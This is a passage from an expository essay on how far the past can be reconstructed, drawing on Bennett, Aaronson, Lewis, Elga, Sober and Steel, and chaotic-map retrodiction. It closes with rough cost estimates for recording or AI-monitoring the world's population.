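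The larger estimate comes to about 4 × 10³⁰ bits per square metre of the Earth's surface per year. Bennett gives 10³⁰, to the nearest power of ten, assuming 300 watts per square metre. He assumed 200 in an earlier lecture, *A Quantum View of the Origin of Randomness, Classicality and Complexity* (2008). The true average is about 235, but the difference hardly matters here.

Rock is the most durable natural record because its crystals can hold a pattern of defects for geological ages. Bennett estimates that newly formed rock can capture about 10²² bits per square metre per year, but his assumptions (a crust 10 km thick that stores one bit per cubic nanometre and lasts 100 million years) give 10²³. Even with the higher figure, the Earth exports tens of millions of times more bits each year than its rock can store. At one bit per cubic nanometre, one second's outflow would fill nearly 70 cubic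 kilometres, and a store the size of the planet would be full in about 500 years.

The jostling of the Earth's atoms involves far more bits, which Bennett estimates at about a million years' worth of the outflow. He doubts that these bits would help, because the atoms are entangled with radiation that has mostly escaped, and what remains reveals little without it. Running the laws of physics backwards would require the escaped radiation as well as the Earth, even if those laws are reversible.

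In a comment on Aaronson's 2015 post on privacy, a reader who described Bennett's argument added that sunlight keeps bringing in new information, which also needs room. By the same formula, sunlight brings in only about a twentieth as much entropy as the Earth sends out. Bennett argues that even if a perfectly orderly laser beam replaced the Sun, so that no entropy came in, the escape of entangled radiation would be enough to scramble what stayed behind.

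### Facts with many copies

Bennett's calculation rules out a complete microscopic record, but human affairs make up a tiny part of the microstate. He estimates that a video of the Earth's entire surface, with a resolution of one millimetre and one millisecond, would take about 10¹⁶ bits per square metre per year. That is a millionth of his lower figure for what new rock could hold, so the Earth would have room to store the video if someone recorded it. Such a record doesn't form in the rock on its own, because natural processes scramble the information before the rock sets.

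The reader who commented on Aaronson's post also noted that the argument has a limit, because the more macroscopic a fact is, the more microscopic copies of it exist, and the less likely it is that all of them escape. For example, when a raindrop makes a crater in mud, light reflected from the crater produces many copies of the crater's position.

However, a fact can be lost even if it has many copies. Bennett shows a 1965 photograph of raindrop craters in a dry river bed in Las Vegas. Rain washed the craters away a few days later, and by then the light that had bounced off them was far out in space. Without the photograph, there might be no record of them on Earth. By contrast, the gold rings that Venetians dropped into their lagoon in an annual ceremony are still there, though nobody knows exactly where. A fact is therefore safest if some of its copies are in durable materials. In the abstract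 *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa*, Bennett describes information that people have spread widely enough as "unlikely to be forgotten".

Bennett also draws the more radical conclusion that once the last copy has left the Earth, people have little justification for believing that the drop fell in one place rather than another. He concedes that this is partly a matter of taste, and a colleague of his prefers to think of the lost past as real. On either view, nobody on Earth can recover the drop's position.

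### Surrounding the Earth with mirrors

Aaronson replied that beings in the far future could keep the information recoverable by surrounding the Earth, or perhaps the solar system, with perfect mirrors. In principle this answers Bennett's argument, but only for radiation that leaves after the mirrors are in place, because mirrors built today could never catch up with light that left Earth in 1950.

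They would also have to return a great deal. Aaronson explains in another comment that once quantum information is thoroughly mixed, an observer can learn almost nothing about any part of the original without measuring at least half of everything that was mixed. Bennett warns that sending back enough heat to reconstruct anything would badly overheat the Earth.

If the mirrors let sunlight in but returned half of the Earth's heat, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much to lose the same energy as before. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature at which the Earth radiates would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, from 255 to 303 kelvin, a warming of 48 °C. Mirrors that also blocked sunlight would prevent the overheating but leave the planet dark.

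Bennett considers that a fast enough probe might catch the radiation without mirrors after an immense chase, because the space between the stars is not quite empty and light crosses it very slightly slower than it would cross a perfect vacuum. He thinks the accelerating expansion of the universe probably rules this out.

### The cosmological horizon

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and astronomers attribute the acceleration to an unknown cause that they call dark energy. If the acceleration continues, light sent today towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive, because the remaining gap grows too quickly. The boundary beyond which this happens is the cosmological event horizon. With c for the speed of light, its distance at time t is

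R = c × a(t) ∫ dt′/a(t′), with the integral running from t to infinity,

where a is the scale factor, which describes how much space has stretched. The integral adds up the ground that light can cover in all future time, giving less weight to later moments because space will have stretched more by then.

Ord puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light-years. He also writes that distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Steady growth at that rate would put the horizon at 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years, close to his figure for today's less regular expansion.

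An event that happens today beyond the cosmic event horizon will never be visible from here, but astronomers can still see much more distant regions as they were in the past. In present-day distances, the edge of the observable universe is 46.4 billion light-years away, and waiting forever would extend this to 62.9 billion. An observer travelling at nearly the speed of light could choose to see places up to 79.4 billion light-years from here.

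Astronomers can see some galaxies that have always receded from us faster than light, as a reader of Aaronson's post pointed out. Faster-than-light recession therefore isn't quite the right test for the horizon, although the post explained the horizon by saying that sufficiently distant galaxies always recede that fast. Galaxies about 14.4 billion light-years away recede at the speed of light, and light emitted today from slightly farther away can still reach us.

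The horizon may not exist. A universe has a future event horizon only if its expansion accelerates (*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2*, 2026), and results from DESI, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, suggest that dark energy may be changing. *ΛCDM* (2025) puts the combined evidence from DESI and other observations at three to four sigma, a signal that chance alone would produce between about once in 370 tries and once in 16,000. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues found that one model of decaying dark energy favours a future in which the universe might eventually collapse (*Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, 2025).

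Uneven matter could in principle make constant dark energy appear to change. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe with constant dark energy. One of them inferred values consistent with DESI's.

For human secrets, the outcome makes little practical difference. The light from the 1950 walk has travelled only 76 light-years, but its head start puts it out of reach. Without a horizon, Bennett's immense chase might succeed, but the probe would still have to collect enough of the light to yield any information.

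### Inferring what no signal has shown

An observer can sometimes know about an event before any signal from it arrives. A reader of Aaronson's post gave the example of someone who has hacked the American president's flight plan and watches the president board the plane. That person knows with good probability where the president will be for the next few hours. This requires no faster-than-light signal, because the observer infers the president's location from the plan and the boarding, which are both in the observer's past light cone.

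A real example is the spacecraft Voyager 1, which NASA calculated would be one light-day from Earth at 2:16:07 a.m. Pacific time on 18 November 2026. Strickland (2025) had already reported the coming milestone, eleven months ahead, in *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*. A signal sent from the spacecraft at that moment would take a day to arrive. NASA expected confirmation on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*.

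The same spacecraft also shows how such inferences can fail. On 14 November, NASA's engineers found that Voyager's radio signal was still arriving but no longer contained any data. They could not have inferred the fault from the spacecraft's path, so they learned of it only from a signal that had been travelling for almost a day.

Even perfect knowledge of the past light cone would not make every prediction certain. The blog post *Can We Predict the Past?* points out that an observer's future also depends on conditions outside that cone. What happens on Earth an hour from now could depend on anything within a light-hour, including a solar flare that erupted five minutes ago, which nobody here can have seen yet.

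A reasoner cannot infer the outcome of a purely random event, just as studying genetics cannot show whether a particular person inherited the Huntington's gene. An observer on Earth who wants to know whether a particular radioactive atom on Mars has decayed must wait for a signal from Mars, which can travel no faster than light.

Ord writes that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue much the same beyond the regions they can see. But nobody today can confirm this by observation because, as *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* stresses, no signal can reach us from beyond the horizon set by the time light has had to travel.

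## Can the past be reconstructed from its traces?

Most of what people know about the past comes from things that stayed on Earth, such as bones, documents and ash. How much an observer can learn from them depends on what has happened to them since.

### Burned paper and charred scrolls

The laws of physics are reversible, so in principle the words of a burned letter survive in its ash, smoke and light. Aaronson nevertheless writes that no technology we have, or could "even seriously envision", would piece the words together. The second law of thermodynamics would allow it, because entropy could increase elsewhere to offset the decrease in the ash. The obstacle is the number of particles. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, contains only 24,000 bits, but a 5-gram sheet burns to about 2 × 10²³ molecules of carbon dioxide and water vapour, each of which collides with others billions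 of times a second.

A reader objected that an observer with good enough detectors could record the final state and simulate the fire in reverse, without having to unburn the paper. Aaronson agreed, but thought that detectors that accurate would in practice amount to complete control over the region.

Some charred documents can still be read. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a library of papyrus scrolls in the Roman town of Herculaneum. The heat turned them into lumps of charcoal that tend to crumble when unrolled. X-ray scans can map the rolled-up layers, but the ink hardly shows because it is mostly carbon, like the charred papyrus. Researchers therefore trained software to recognize the slight changes in texture where there is ink. In early 2024, three students won a public competition, the Vesuvius Challenge, by reading more than 2,000 Greek characters in an unopened scroll.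 In 2025, researchers read the title of another unopened scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus.

The students had read only about a twentieth of their scroll, but that part made sense by itself because the ink was still where the scribe had put it. If a letter burns completely, however, no part of the ash corresponds to a particular word.

### Do events leave more traces than anyone needs?

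The philosopher David Lewis (1979) imagined President Nixon pressing a button to launch nuclear missiles, but the signal vanishing before it reaches them. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the wire is slightly warm, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying an image of his finger is travelling into space. To erase all evidence that he pressed the button, someone would have to remove every one of these traces, each by a different method.

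Lewis calls a set of conditions a determinant of a fact if the conditions together guarantee it, given the laws of nature, and none of them is superfluous. He suggested that almost every event has a huge number of separate determinants at later times, because many different combinations of its traces would each be enough to establish it. Events have far fewer determinants at earlier times, a difference Lewis named the asymmetry of overdetermination. His example of an event with more than one earlier determinant is a death in which two bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Ripples on a pond show the same asymmetry, since any small stretch of the expanding wave is evidence of where the stone fell.

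Lewis was explaining why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round, so it didn't matter to him whether anyone could use the traces. He wrote that most traces are so minute, dispersed or complicated that "no human detective could ever read them".

Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, used Lewis's idea to defend geology, palaeontology and other sciences of the past. Henry Gee, an editor of *Nature*, had written that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because nobody can test them by experiment. Cleland replied that historical scientists have a different advantage, because past events leave many traces. An eruption scatters ash, pumice and lava over a wide area, and a geologist needs only a small sample to infer that it happened. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because eruptions depend on many conditions,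 some of them unknown.

In Cleland's account, historical scientists think of several rival explanations and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains much better than the others. One example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Geologists found unusually high levels of iridium in a layer of rock from that time. This metal is rare at the Earth's surface but more common in meteorites and deep inside the Earth, so it could have come from an impact or from volcanoes. The same layer turned out to contain large amounts of quartz deformed by a violent shock, and no known volcanic process could produce so much of it. That settled the case for an impact, although researchers still had to show that the dinosaurs died out quickly at around the same time.

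In *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland (2011) also uses the asymmetry to justify a rule these scientists often follow, which is to prefer an explanation that traces several clues to a common cause.

### A fried egg with a false history

Lewis's claim is stronger than Cleland's argument requires. He thought it plausible that a small set of an event's traces guarantees that the event happened, while Cleland allowed that the traces might only make it highly probable. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* gives a good reason to prefer the weaker claim.

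In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If someone took the exact state of the world at 8:05 and ran the laws of physics backwards, the egg would uncook and leap back into its shell. For that to happen, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air must converge on the egg at the right moment. But if someone first shifted a few molecules in the pan, those molecules would bump into their neighbours slightly differently, the disturbance would spread, and the waves would never converge. In this altered history, the egg has been lying in the pan all along and nobody cracked it.

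At 8:05, though, the two worlds are almost identical. In both, Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour has a video that appears to show her doing it. In the altered world she never cracked it, so the memory and the video are false. A set of traces that omits even a few molecules therefore does not guarantee that the event took place.

The laws of physics alone allow that Gretta's egg had always been in the pan, and that the memory and the video arose by an absurd coincidence. To reject this, as any sane person would, an observer also has to assume that the past was ordinary and that cooked eggs come from raw ones.

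The egg also shows why running equations backwards is unreliable, since most small errors in recording the final state would lead to a false past like the altered one. If an observer ran the equations backwards from slightly inaccurate data about a burned letter, the calculation would most likely produce a past in which the ash had never been a letter. The observer would do better to start with possible letters, calculate how each would burn, and compare the results with the ash.

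### Traces that decay, and a lost bet

*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (Turner, 2005) argues that Lewis could be right about the number of traces even if investigators cannot choose between two accounts of the past. Erosion, decay and cleaning destroy a great deal of evidence, and what remains may fit both accounts equally well. Turner thinks this problem is more common in historical science than in experimental science. That seems right, because an experimenter can often decide between two accounts by running another experiment, but nobody can repeat a past event such as the extinction of the dinosaurs.

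One of his examples was the colour of dinosaurs. Soft tissue rarely survives, and in 2005 what was known about fossilization suggested that the evidence had disappeared long ago. Researchers then found that fossil feathers contain the remains of melanosomes, tiny packets of pigment. Their shape is related to colour in living birds, so it could provide clues to the colour of the fossil feathers. By 2010, a team had inferred that a small feathered dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had dark stripes on its tail.

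Turner (2015) admitted in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* that he had lost his "epistemic bet against science". He still thinks the episode matters less to the wider dispute than it seems. One surprising success shows that experts can misjudge what a trace contains, but not how often they do. Turner adds that it is hard to find a rule that would have ruled out this bet without also ruling out many reasonable ones. Some palaeontologists are not convinced that he lost. According to The Scientist's *Debate on dinosaur colors persists after 15 years*, they doubt that melanosome shape alone can reveal how an animal looked.

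Whether the surviving traces can answer a question often depends on how detailed the answer must be. The same fossils might show that an adult dinosaur had a striped tail but not whether its young had one too. Ash in a grate may show that someone burned paper but not what was written on it. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed to research on unscrambling eggs, and Aaronson replied that it seemed to restore some of the proteins in egg white but not their original positions. Optimists and pessimists about the past can therefore both be right about the same event if their questions require different levels of detail. To answer a more detailed question, investigators need more detailed evidence or, as with the feathers, a better theory for interpreting the evidence they have.

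An observer can sometimes infer one past fact from another. Currie gives the example of sauropods, the huge long-necked dinosaurs. Warm-blooded animals need a lot of energy, so if sauropods were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts. Someone could infer this without finding any fossilized meals. Likewise, if a family's papers show that it kept a horse in 1950, somebody must have fed the horse, even if the feed bills are gone. But inferences like these only narrow down the possibilities, and they would not show what two people said to each other on a walk that year.

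### How quickly a record loses information

*Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) uses two theorems to describe how information about the past fades. One is the data processing inequality, under which a record passed along a single chain can lose information about the chain's start but never gain any.

The other is the Markov chain convergence theorem. It applies to a system that moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and don't change over time. The system must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must not be locked into a repeating cycle. The mutual information between the past and the present then falls exponentially towards zero as the time between them grows.

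Suppose that the two people on the 1950 walk came to a fork and turned either left or right, with equal probability. One of them tells a friend, who tells another, and so on, and each retelling has a 1% chance of reversing the answer. If p is the chance of a reversal, the chance that the answer is right after n retellings is

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

After 10 retellings, the answer is right 91% of the time and contains 0.56 bits of information about the turn. After 100 retellings, it is right 57% of the time and contains 0.013 bits.

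More witnesses can make up for the loss. If the walker told the story to 300 people, and each began a separate chain of 100 retellings, a majority vote among the final versions would be right about 99% of the time. The number of chains needed to keep that accuracy doubles about every 17 retellings, so chains of 200 retellings would require about 17,500.

The chains must separate early. Suppose the story passes through one chain for 50 retellings, and the last person then tells 300 others, whose chains run for another 50. Each final version is still right 57% of the time, but all 300 share any mistake made in the first half. The person in the middle is right only 68% of the time, so a vote can't be right more often than that, even with a million chains. Historians face the same problem when many newspapers repeat one agency's report.

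This is also why an older event can be easier to recover than a newer one. Sober and Steel point out that a distant ancestor may have left many more living descendants than a recent one. Each lineage loses information over time, but branching creates new lineages that can make up for the loss. In the retelling example, some information about the turn will survive indefinitely if people keep passing the story on to enough listeners that the number of versions grows by more than about 4.1% per round.

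Sober and Steel report that when there are two possible states and errors are equally likely in either direction, copies made directly from the original are always better evidence of its state than the same number made through intermediaries. This can fail for some similar processes with five or more states.

### Records that never fade completely

The convergence theorem does not apply to a system that can enter a state it never leaves. Sober and Steel consider a population in which every individual has either trait A or trait B. At each moment, one individual produces a copy of itself and one dies, both chosen at random. Without mutation, every individual eventually has the same trait, and the other trait never returns.

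If neither trait has an advantage, the chance that A will take over equals its initial share of the population. A population that began with 5% A has a one in twenty chance of ending up all A, while one that began with 100% A is certain to. Finding that everyone now has A therefore favours a start at 100% over a start at 5% by 20 to 1, even after a billion years. Sober and Steel mention a convention that counts a ratio of 8 as strong evidence.

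The strength of the evidence depends on why A spread. In a population of 100, if individuals with A were 10% more likely to reproduce, A would often take over even if it started out rare, and the ratio would fall to about 2.6. If they were 10% less likely to reproduce, A would almost never take over from 5%, and the ratio would be more than 50,000. Darwin made a related point about common ancestry. The fins that whales and fish share are poor evidence that they are closely related, because fins are useful to anything that swims. Similarly, finding an employee at her desk at nine in the morning is poor evidence of where she spent the night, because her job would have brought her there from almost anywhere.

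### Hills, bowls and retrodiction entropy

Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, define a measure of how uncertain the past remains after someone has examined the present. Let P₀(α) be the probability, before any observation, that a system started in state α. Let T(ω|α) be the probability that a system that started in α is now in state ω. By Bayes' theorem, an observer who finds it in ω should give each possible start the probability

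R(α|ω) = T(ω|α) P₀(α) / P(ω),

where P(ω) is the overall probability of finding ω. The retrodiction entropy is the entropy of these probabilities:

S(ω) = −Σ R(α|ω) log R(α|ω), summed over every possible start α.

The observer's remaining uncertainty about the start is zero if only one start is possible. Averaged over everything the observer might find, it equals H(X₀) − I(X₀;Xₜ), the original uncertainty about the start minus the information the present provides about it. For the turn on the 1950 walk, it is 0.44 bits after 10 retellings and 0.987 bits after 100.

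Inferring the past can be easier or harder than predicting the future. Rupprecht and Vural prove that the average uncertainty about a system's starting state, given its final state, equals the average uncertainty about its final state, given its starting state, minus the increase in the system's overall entropy. In equilibrium, overall entropy doesn't change, so the past is as hard to infer as the future is to predict. The past is easier to infer if the system is spreading out, and harder if it is drawing together. In the morning, for example, it is easy to predict that commuters will arrive at the station but hard to say which street each of them came from. When they leave the station in the evening, their destinations are harder to work out than where they came from.

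Rupprecht and Vural also studied small particles pushed about at random by collisions with a surrounding fluid. Their results depend on the shape of the landscape. On flat ground, a particle wanders. In a bowl, a force pulls it back towards the centre, and on a rounded hill, a force pushes it away from the top. Both forces grow with distance. Let D measure the strength of the random motion and k the strength of the force. Their formulas imply that an observer who sees where one particle is at time t, and had no idea where it started, can infer its starting point with the following uncertainty in each direction.

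| Landscape | Variance of the inferred start | Typical error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2Dt | 2.4 cm |
| Bowl | (D/k)(e^(2kt) − 1) | 20 cm |
| Hill | (D/k)(1 − e^(−2kt)) | 1.0 cm |

The last column assumes that D is 1 square centimetre per second and k is 1 per second. On flat ground, the error keeps growing, but more and more slowly. In the bowl, it grows exponentially because the force pulls every particle toward the same place, and the random motion then hides the small differences that remain. On the hill, it levels off at 1 cm.

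The hill preserves evidence of where a particle started because it magnifies small differences. A particle that starts slightly to the left of the top will probably end up far to the left, and later collisions are too weak to bring it back. This magnification makes the final position hard to predict, but it also helps an observer work out afterwards where the particle started. Many human events magnify small differences in the same way. A brief hesitation over a job offer might determine which city someone lives in for the next forty years.

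A real hill would end somewhere. If the particles rolled down into a closed valley, they would gradually lose any trace of which side they had come from.

### Eight possible pasts

Laws that leave nothing to chance can also lose information about the past, if two different pasts lead to the same present. Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, a simple rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

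x → 4x(1 − x).

Starting from 0.35, three steps give 0.91, 0.3276 and 0.88111296. Suppose an observer knows the rule and the last number exactly and wants to find the first. To go back one step from a number y, the observer calculates

x = 0.5 ± √(0.25 − y/4),

which usually has two answers. The number before 0.88111296 could have been 0.3276 or 0.6724. Each of these also has two possible predecessors, and so does each of those, which leaves eight candidates for the start: 0.02303…, 0.05667…, 0.2688…, 0.35, 0.65, 0.7312…, 0.94333… and 0.97697….

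Eight equally likely candidates leave 3 bits of uncertainty, and each further step back normally adds another bit. After 15 steps there are 32,768 candidates. They all lead to exactly the same number, so measuring the present more accurately would not narrow them down.

Dingle and colleagues propose ranking the candidates by simplicity. Two of the eight, 0.35 and 0.65, have only two decimal places, while the others have infinitely many. If the starting number was short, it must be one of these two. Ranking by simplicity can't determine which, because they are equally short and both lead to 0.91 at the first step.

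The approach becomes more useful as the number of steps grows. Only 99 numbers between 0 and 1 have two decimal places or fewer. An observer who knows that the start was one of them never has more than 99 candidates, or 6.6 bits of uncertainty, even when the full list contains thousands. In general, few things have short descriptions, so a simple starting point eventually stands out in a long list of mostly complicated ones. Dingle and colleagues tested this on 100 starting values with one or two decimal places, using the length of the compressed digits as a rough measure of complexity. The true start usually ranked among the simplest candidates. The reason, which they call "somewhat trivial", is that nearly all the other candidates had endless digits.

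The starting value is harder to identify when the other candidates are also simple. The tent map doubles a number below one half and, for a number above one half, doubles its distance from 1. Starting from 0.4, the first step gives 0.8 and the second returns to 0.4. The starting values that lead to 0.4 in two steps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and none is simpler than the rest. After more steps, most candidates have longer decimals, so choosing the simplest one starts to work. Starting values with more digits need more steps before they stand out.

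Preferring simple candidates helps only if the past was simple. If someone picked the starting value at random from the list of candidates, no method could beat guessing. Almost every number between 0 and 1 has endless digits with no pattern, so a starting value from nature would probably be no simpler than the other candidates. Dingle and colleagues also acknowledge that noise can defeat the method, that physical measurements never have the perfect accuracy it assumes, and that the list of candidates doubles with every step.

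A crude sensor that recorded only whether each of the first three numbers was above or below one half would have been enough to pick out 0.35 from the eight candidates, because the two possible predecessors of a number lie on opposite sides of one half. With those three bits, the observer would not have needed to assume anything about simplicity.

Rupprecht and Vural studied the same rule with the 4 replaced by an adjustable number r, and with measurements of limited accuracy. When r is 2, almost every start leads to 0.5, so the final value gives no information about the start. When r is just above 3, the numbers end up alternating between two values, and knowing which one occurs at a given step rules out about half the starts. As r rises further, the numbers cycle through four values, then eight, and the final value separates the starts into more groups. The past is easiest to infer around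 r = 3.57, where chaos begins. Above that, chaos mixes the groups together, and inference mostly becomes harder.

### What mixing does to partial evidence

A reader asked Aaronson how much of something must turn to ash before nobody can recover it from what remains. In his rough calculation, a chaotic process thoroughly mixes N unknown bits about the past, and an observer then learns M bits about them from the present. Each new bit halves the number of possible pasts. But the remaining pasts are scattered at random, so the observer learns almost nothing about any particular one of the N bits until M is nearly as large as N.

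For example, suppose 100 bits are unknown and the observer wants to know the first. With 90 bits of information, only 1,024 possible pasts remain out of about 10³⁰. The first bit is 0 in roughly half of them, so the observer's best guess is right only about 51% of the time. With 98 bits, four pasts remain and the best guess is right about 69% of the time, so nearly all the useful information about the first bit comes with the last few bits.

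Aaronson compares this process to an error-correcting code, which spreads each part of a message over the whole transmission so that the message survives when some of the signal is lost. Thorough mixing also spreads each fact over the whole system, but an observer who holds only a small part of the system has almost no information about that fact. Another reader suggested that people who want to be remembered should build error-correcting codes into everything they broadcast.

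The Herculaneum scrolls are readable because this mixing never took place. The heat changed the chemistry of the papyrus but left each written character in its own small patch. A black hole is the opposite extreme. Aaronson explains that physicists think whatever falls into one eventually comes out in its faint radiation, but so scrambled that reading a burned letter from its smoke and ash would be trivial by comparison. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the radiation would also take about 10⁷⁰ years to emerge.

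How long mixing takes depends on the process. Seven riffle shuffles are enough to mix a pack of 52 cards well, but repeatedly moving the top card to a random place would take about 200 moves. Aaronson says mathematicians can prove how long full mixing takes in simple models of physical systems. If mixing is interrupted before then, reconstruction may be computationally easier. For example, someone who knows the original order of a pack and sees it after one riffle shuffle can still find long runs of cards in that order. An observer therefore has a much better chance of reconstructing a letter pulled from the fire half burned than one that burned completely.

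### Is it like breaking a cipher?

Ciphers rely on thorough mixing too. If an attacker tries a 128-bit key with one wrong bit, a strong cipher produces gibberish, with no sign that the guess was close. If retrodiction is like that, an observer has to find the whole answer at once, because a nearly correct past looks no better than a very wrong one.

A reader of Aaronson's post suggested that aliens with unlimited time could reconstruct the past by trying every possible initial state and seeing which led to the present. Aaronson replied that if they knew the present state completely, it would be far quicker to run the equations backwards. The search made more sense if they knew only part of the present state, although chaos would then often defeat it.

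Another reader hoped that rough answers might be easier to get. Perhaps the possible pasts that fit the evidence would include a "most realistic" cluster, whose members were similar enough to be useful. The reader compared this to compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering ordinary data from surprisingly few measurements. These techniques work because ordinary data have patterns. A photograph, for instance, contains large areas of similar colour, so software can fill in much of what the measurements missed. The reader conceded that the results on compressed sensing don't involve chaos, and doubted that today's mathematics could prove anything similar about the past.

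Knowing the patterns of English would help very little in reconstructing a completely burned letter. English is predictable enough that 3,000 characters of it might contain only about 3,000 bits of uncertainty instead of 24,000. But the fire mixed the letter's information with the motions of the molecules in the paper and the air, which the observer doesn't know either. Describing the microstate of the gas from one burned sheet takes more than 10²⁴ bits, and knowing English would remove only about 21,000 of the unknown bits.

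The burned letter is in one respect harder to recover than an encrypted message. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message usually has all of it, so the unlimited reasoner could try every key and recognize the one that produces sensible text. Most of the evidence from the burned letter has drifted away or left as light, and computing power can't replace it.

Rough answers are easier to get when they depend on something that the process does not mix. Fire rearranges atoms but doesn't destroy them. If a burned letter was on mineral-coated paper and written in an old-fashioned ink containing iron, the minerals and the iron are still in the ash. A chemist with an accurate scale might be able to estimate how many sheets someone burned and tell that they had ink on them, but not recover any of the words.

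## What would it cost to observe everything?

An observer who had filmed the letter before it burned would not need to study the ash. But before the fire, someone would have had to buy the camera, point it at the page, power it and connect it to a data store, and then keep the recording. The resource objection is that people who argue for near-omniscience sometimes assume sensors are already everywhere, when the hard part is putting them in place before anyone knows which ones will matter.

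How much the objection matters depends on what the observer wants to record. Filming every person on Earth would be expensive but conceivable, while recording every molecule in a cup of tea would be inconceivable.

### A year of video of everyone

Suppose a camera follows each of the world's 8 billion people all the time and compresses its video to one megabit a second, enough for modest picture quality. Together, the cameras produce 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, or one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes), every second. That is 86 exabytes (10¹⁸ bytes) a day and about 32 zettabytes (10²¹ bytes) a year.

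Each person's share of the video is 3.9 terabytes a year. If storage cost $10 a terabyte, keeping a year of video would cost $39 per person, or $315 billion for everyone. That is roughly a tenth of what the world's governments spend on their armed forces each year.

But storage now costs far more than $10 a terabyte. Kretzschmar (2026) reports in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* that a 20-terabyte drive he bought for $249.99 in November 2024 was on sale for $549.99 in the same shop two years later. Drives for data centres seem to cost even more. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $22,600 for a 30-terabyte solid-state drive, which at that ratio implies about $40 a terabyte for hard drives.

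| Price per terabyte | Storage per person | Storage for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (assumed) | $39 | $315 billion |
| $12.50 (retail, November 2024) | $49 | $394 billion |
| $27.50 (retail, November 2026) | $108 | $867 billion |
| $40 (data centres) | $160 | $1.3 trillion |

Even the figure in the last row is probably too low, because nobody could buy that many drives at the listed price. Factories worldwide ship about 2 zettabytes of hard drives a year, so storing one year of video would take about sixteen years of their output. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the doubling of prices to demand from AI data centres. By February 2026 the two largest makers, Seagate and WD, had almost sold out for the year, according to IT Brew's *What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse* (2026).

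The shortage already affects what people can keep. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, is among the organizations struggling to find drives or paying very high prices for them.

Power is a smaller problem. A year of video would fill 1.6 billion drives of 20 terabytes, and at six watts each they would draw about 9 gigawatts, the output of nine large nuclear reactors. The network links might be harder to provide, because every person's camera would have to upload 11 gigabytes a day, or about 330 a month, even from places with hardly any phone signal.

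### Cameras already installed

An observer could start with sensors that are already in place. China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), or about one for every 2.3 people. For the United States, *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief that put the number at roughly 70 million in 2018. In the brief, employees of OpenAI and Google, among others, argue that the devices and data streams for monitoring a whole population already exist.

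The cameras are already running, but most of them cover car parks, shops and street corners. An essay from March 2026, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that using software to monitor all the cameras in the United States, which it puts at 100 million, would cost about $30 billion a year. It assumes that a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which such models process their input. At 10 cents per million tokens, that comes to $315 a year per camera.

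The estimate covers only reading the frames. Moving the video to the computers and writing down what the model found would cost extra. One frame every ten seconds would show that two people sat together for an hour, but if someone typed a PIN in two seconds, the camera would take no picture of it four times out of five. At two frames a second, the bill would be about $630 billion.

Neighbourhoods already pay for cameras that do a narrower job. *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, an article from the investment firm a16z, says that homeowners' associations could approve a camera subscription of $2,000 to $3,000 a year fairly quickly. In its example, residents could see every car that had passed through on the night of a break-in, and the police made an arrest within hours. The example is favourable and the article promotes Flock, but the case still shows how much one camera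 can do if every car has to pass it.

### Bostrom's $140

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person with a freedom tag fell to around $140 a year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its economic output. Monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year, or about 0.9% of an output of roughly $120 trillion. He adds that if the system worked as intended, it might pay for itself at this price by reducing crime and therefore spending on police, courts and prisons.

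Bostrom gives the $140 as a condition rather than an estimate, and does not itemize it or predict when costs will reach it. Prices from 2026 give a rough idea of how far costs are from that figure.

The tag might be the cheapest part. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, claims in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* that the company's redesigned body camera costs $70, while a normal one costs "I don't know, $7,000". He was promoting his own product, so the figure needs caution. If a $70 tag lasted five years, it would cost $14 a year. Storing its video would cost $108 a year at the November 2026 retail price, and examining a frame every ten seconds would cost another $315. The total, excluding the links and the staff, is about $440 a year, three times Bostrom's figure.

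According to the essay on American cameras, a given level of machine ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. If so, a year later the analysis would cost $32 and the total would be about $150, close to Bostrom's figure. Storage would then be the largest cost. Bostrom's system interprets video as it arrives, so it could reduce this cost by not keeping everything. Keeping each recording for only 30 days would cut it to about $9 per person, but an observer would then lose most of the evidence for answering questions about last year.

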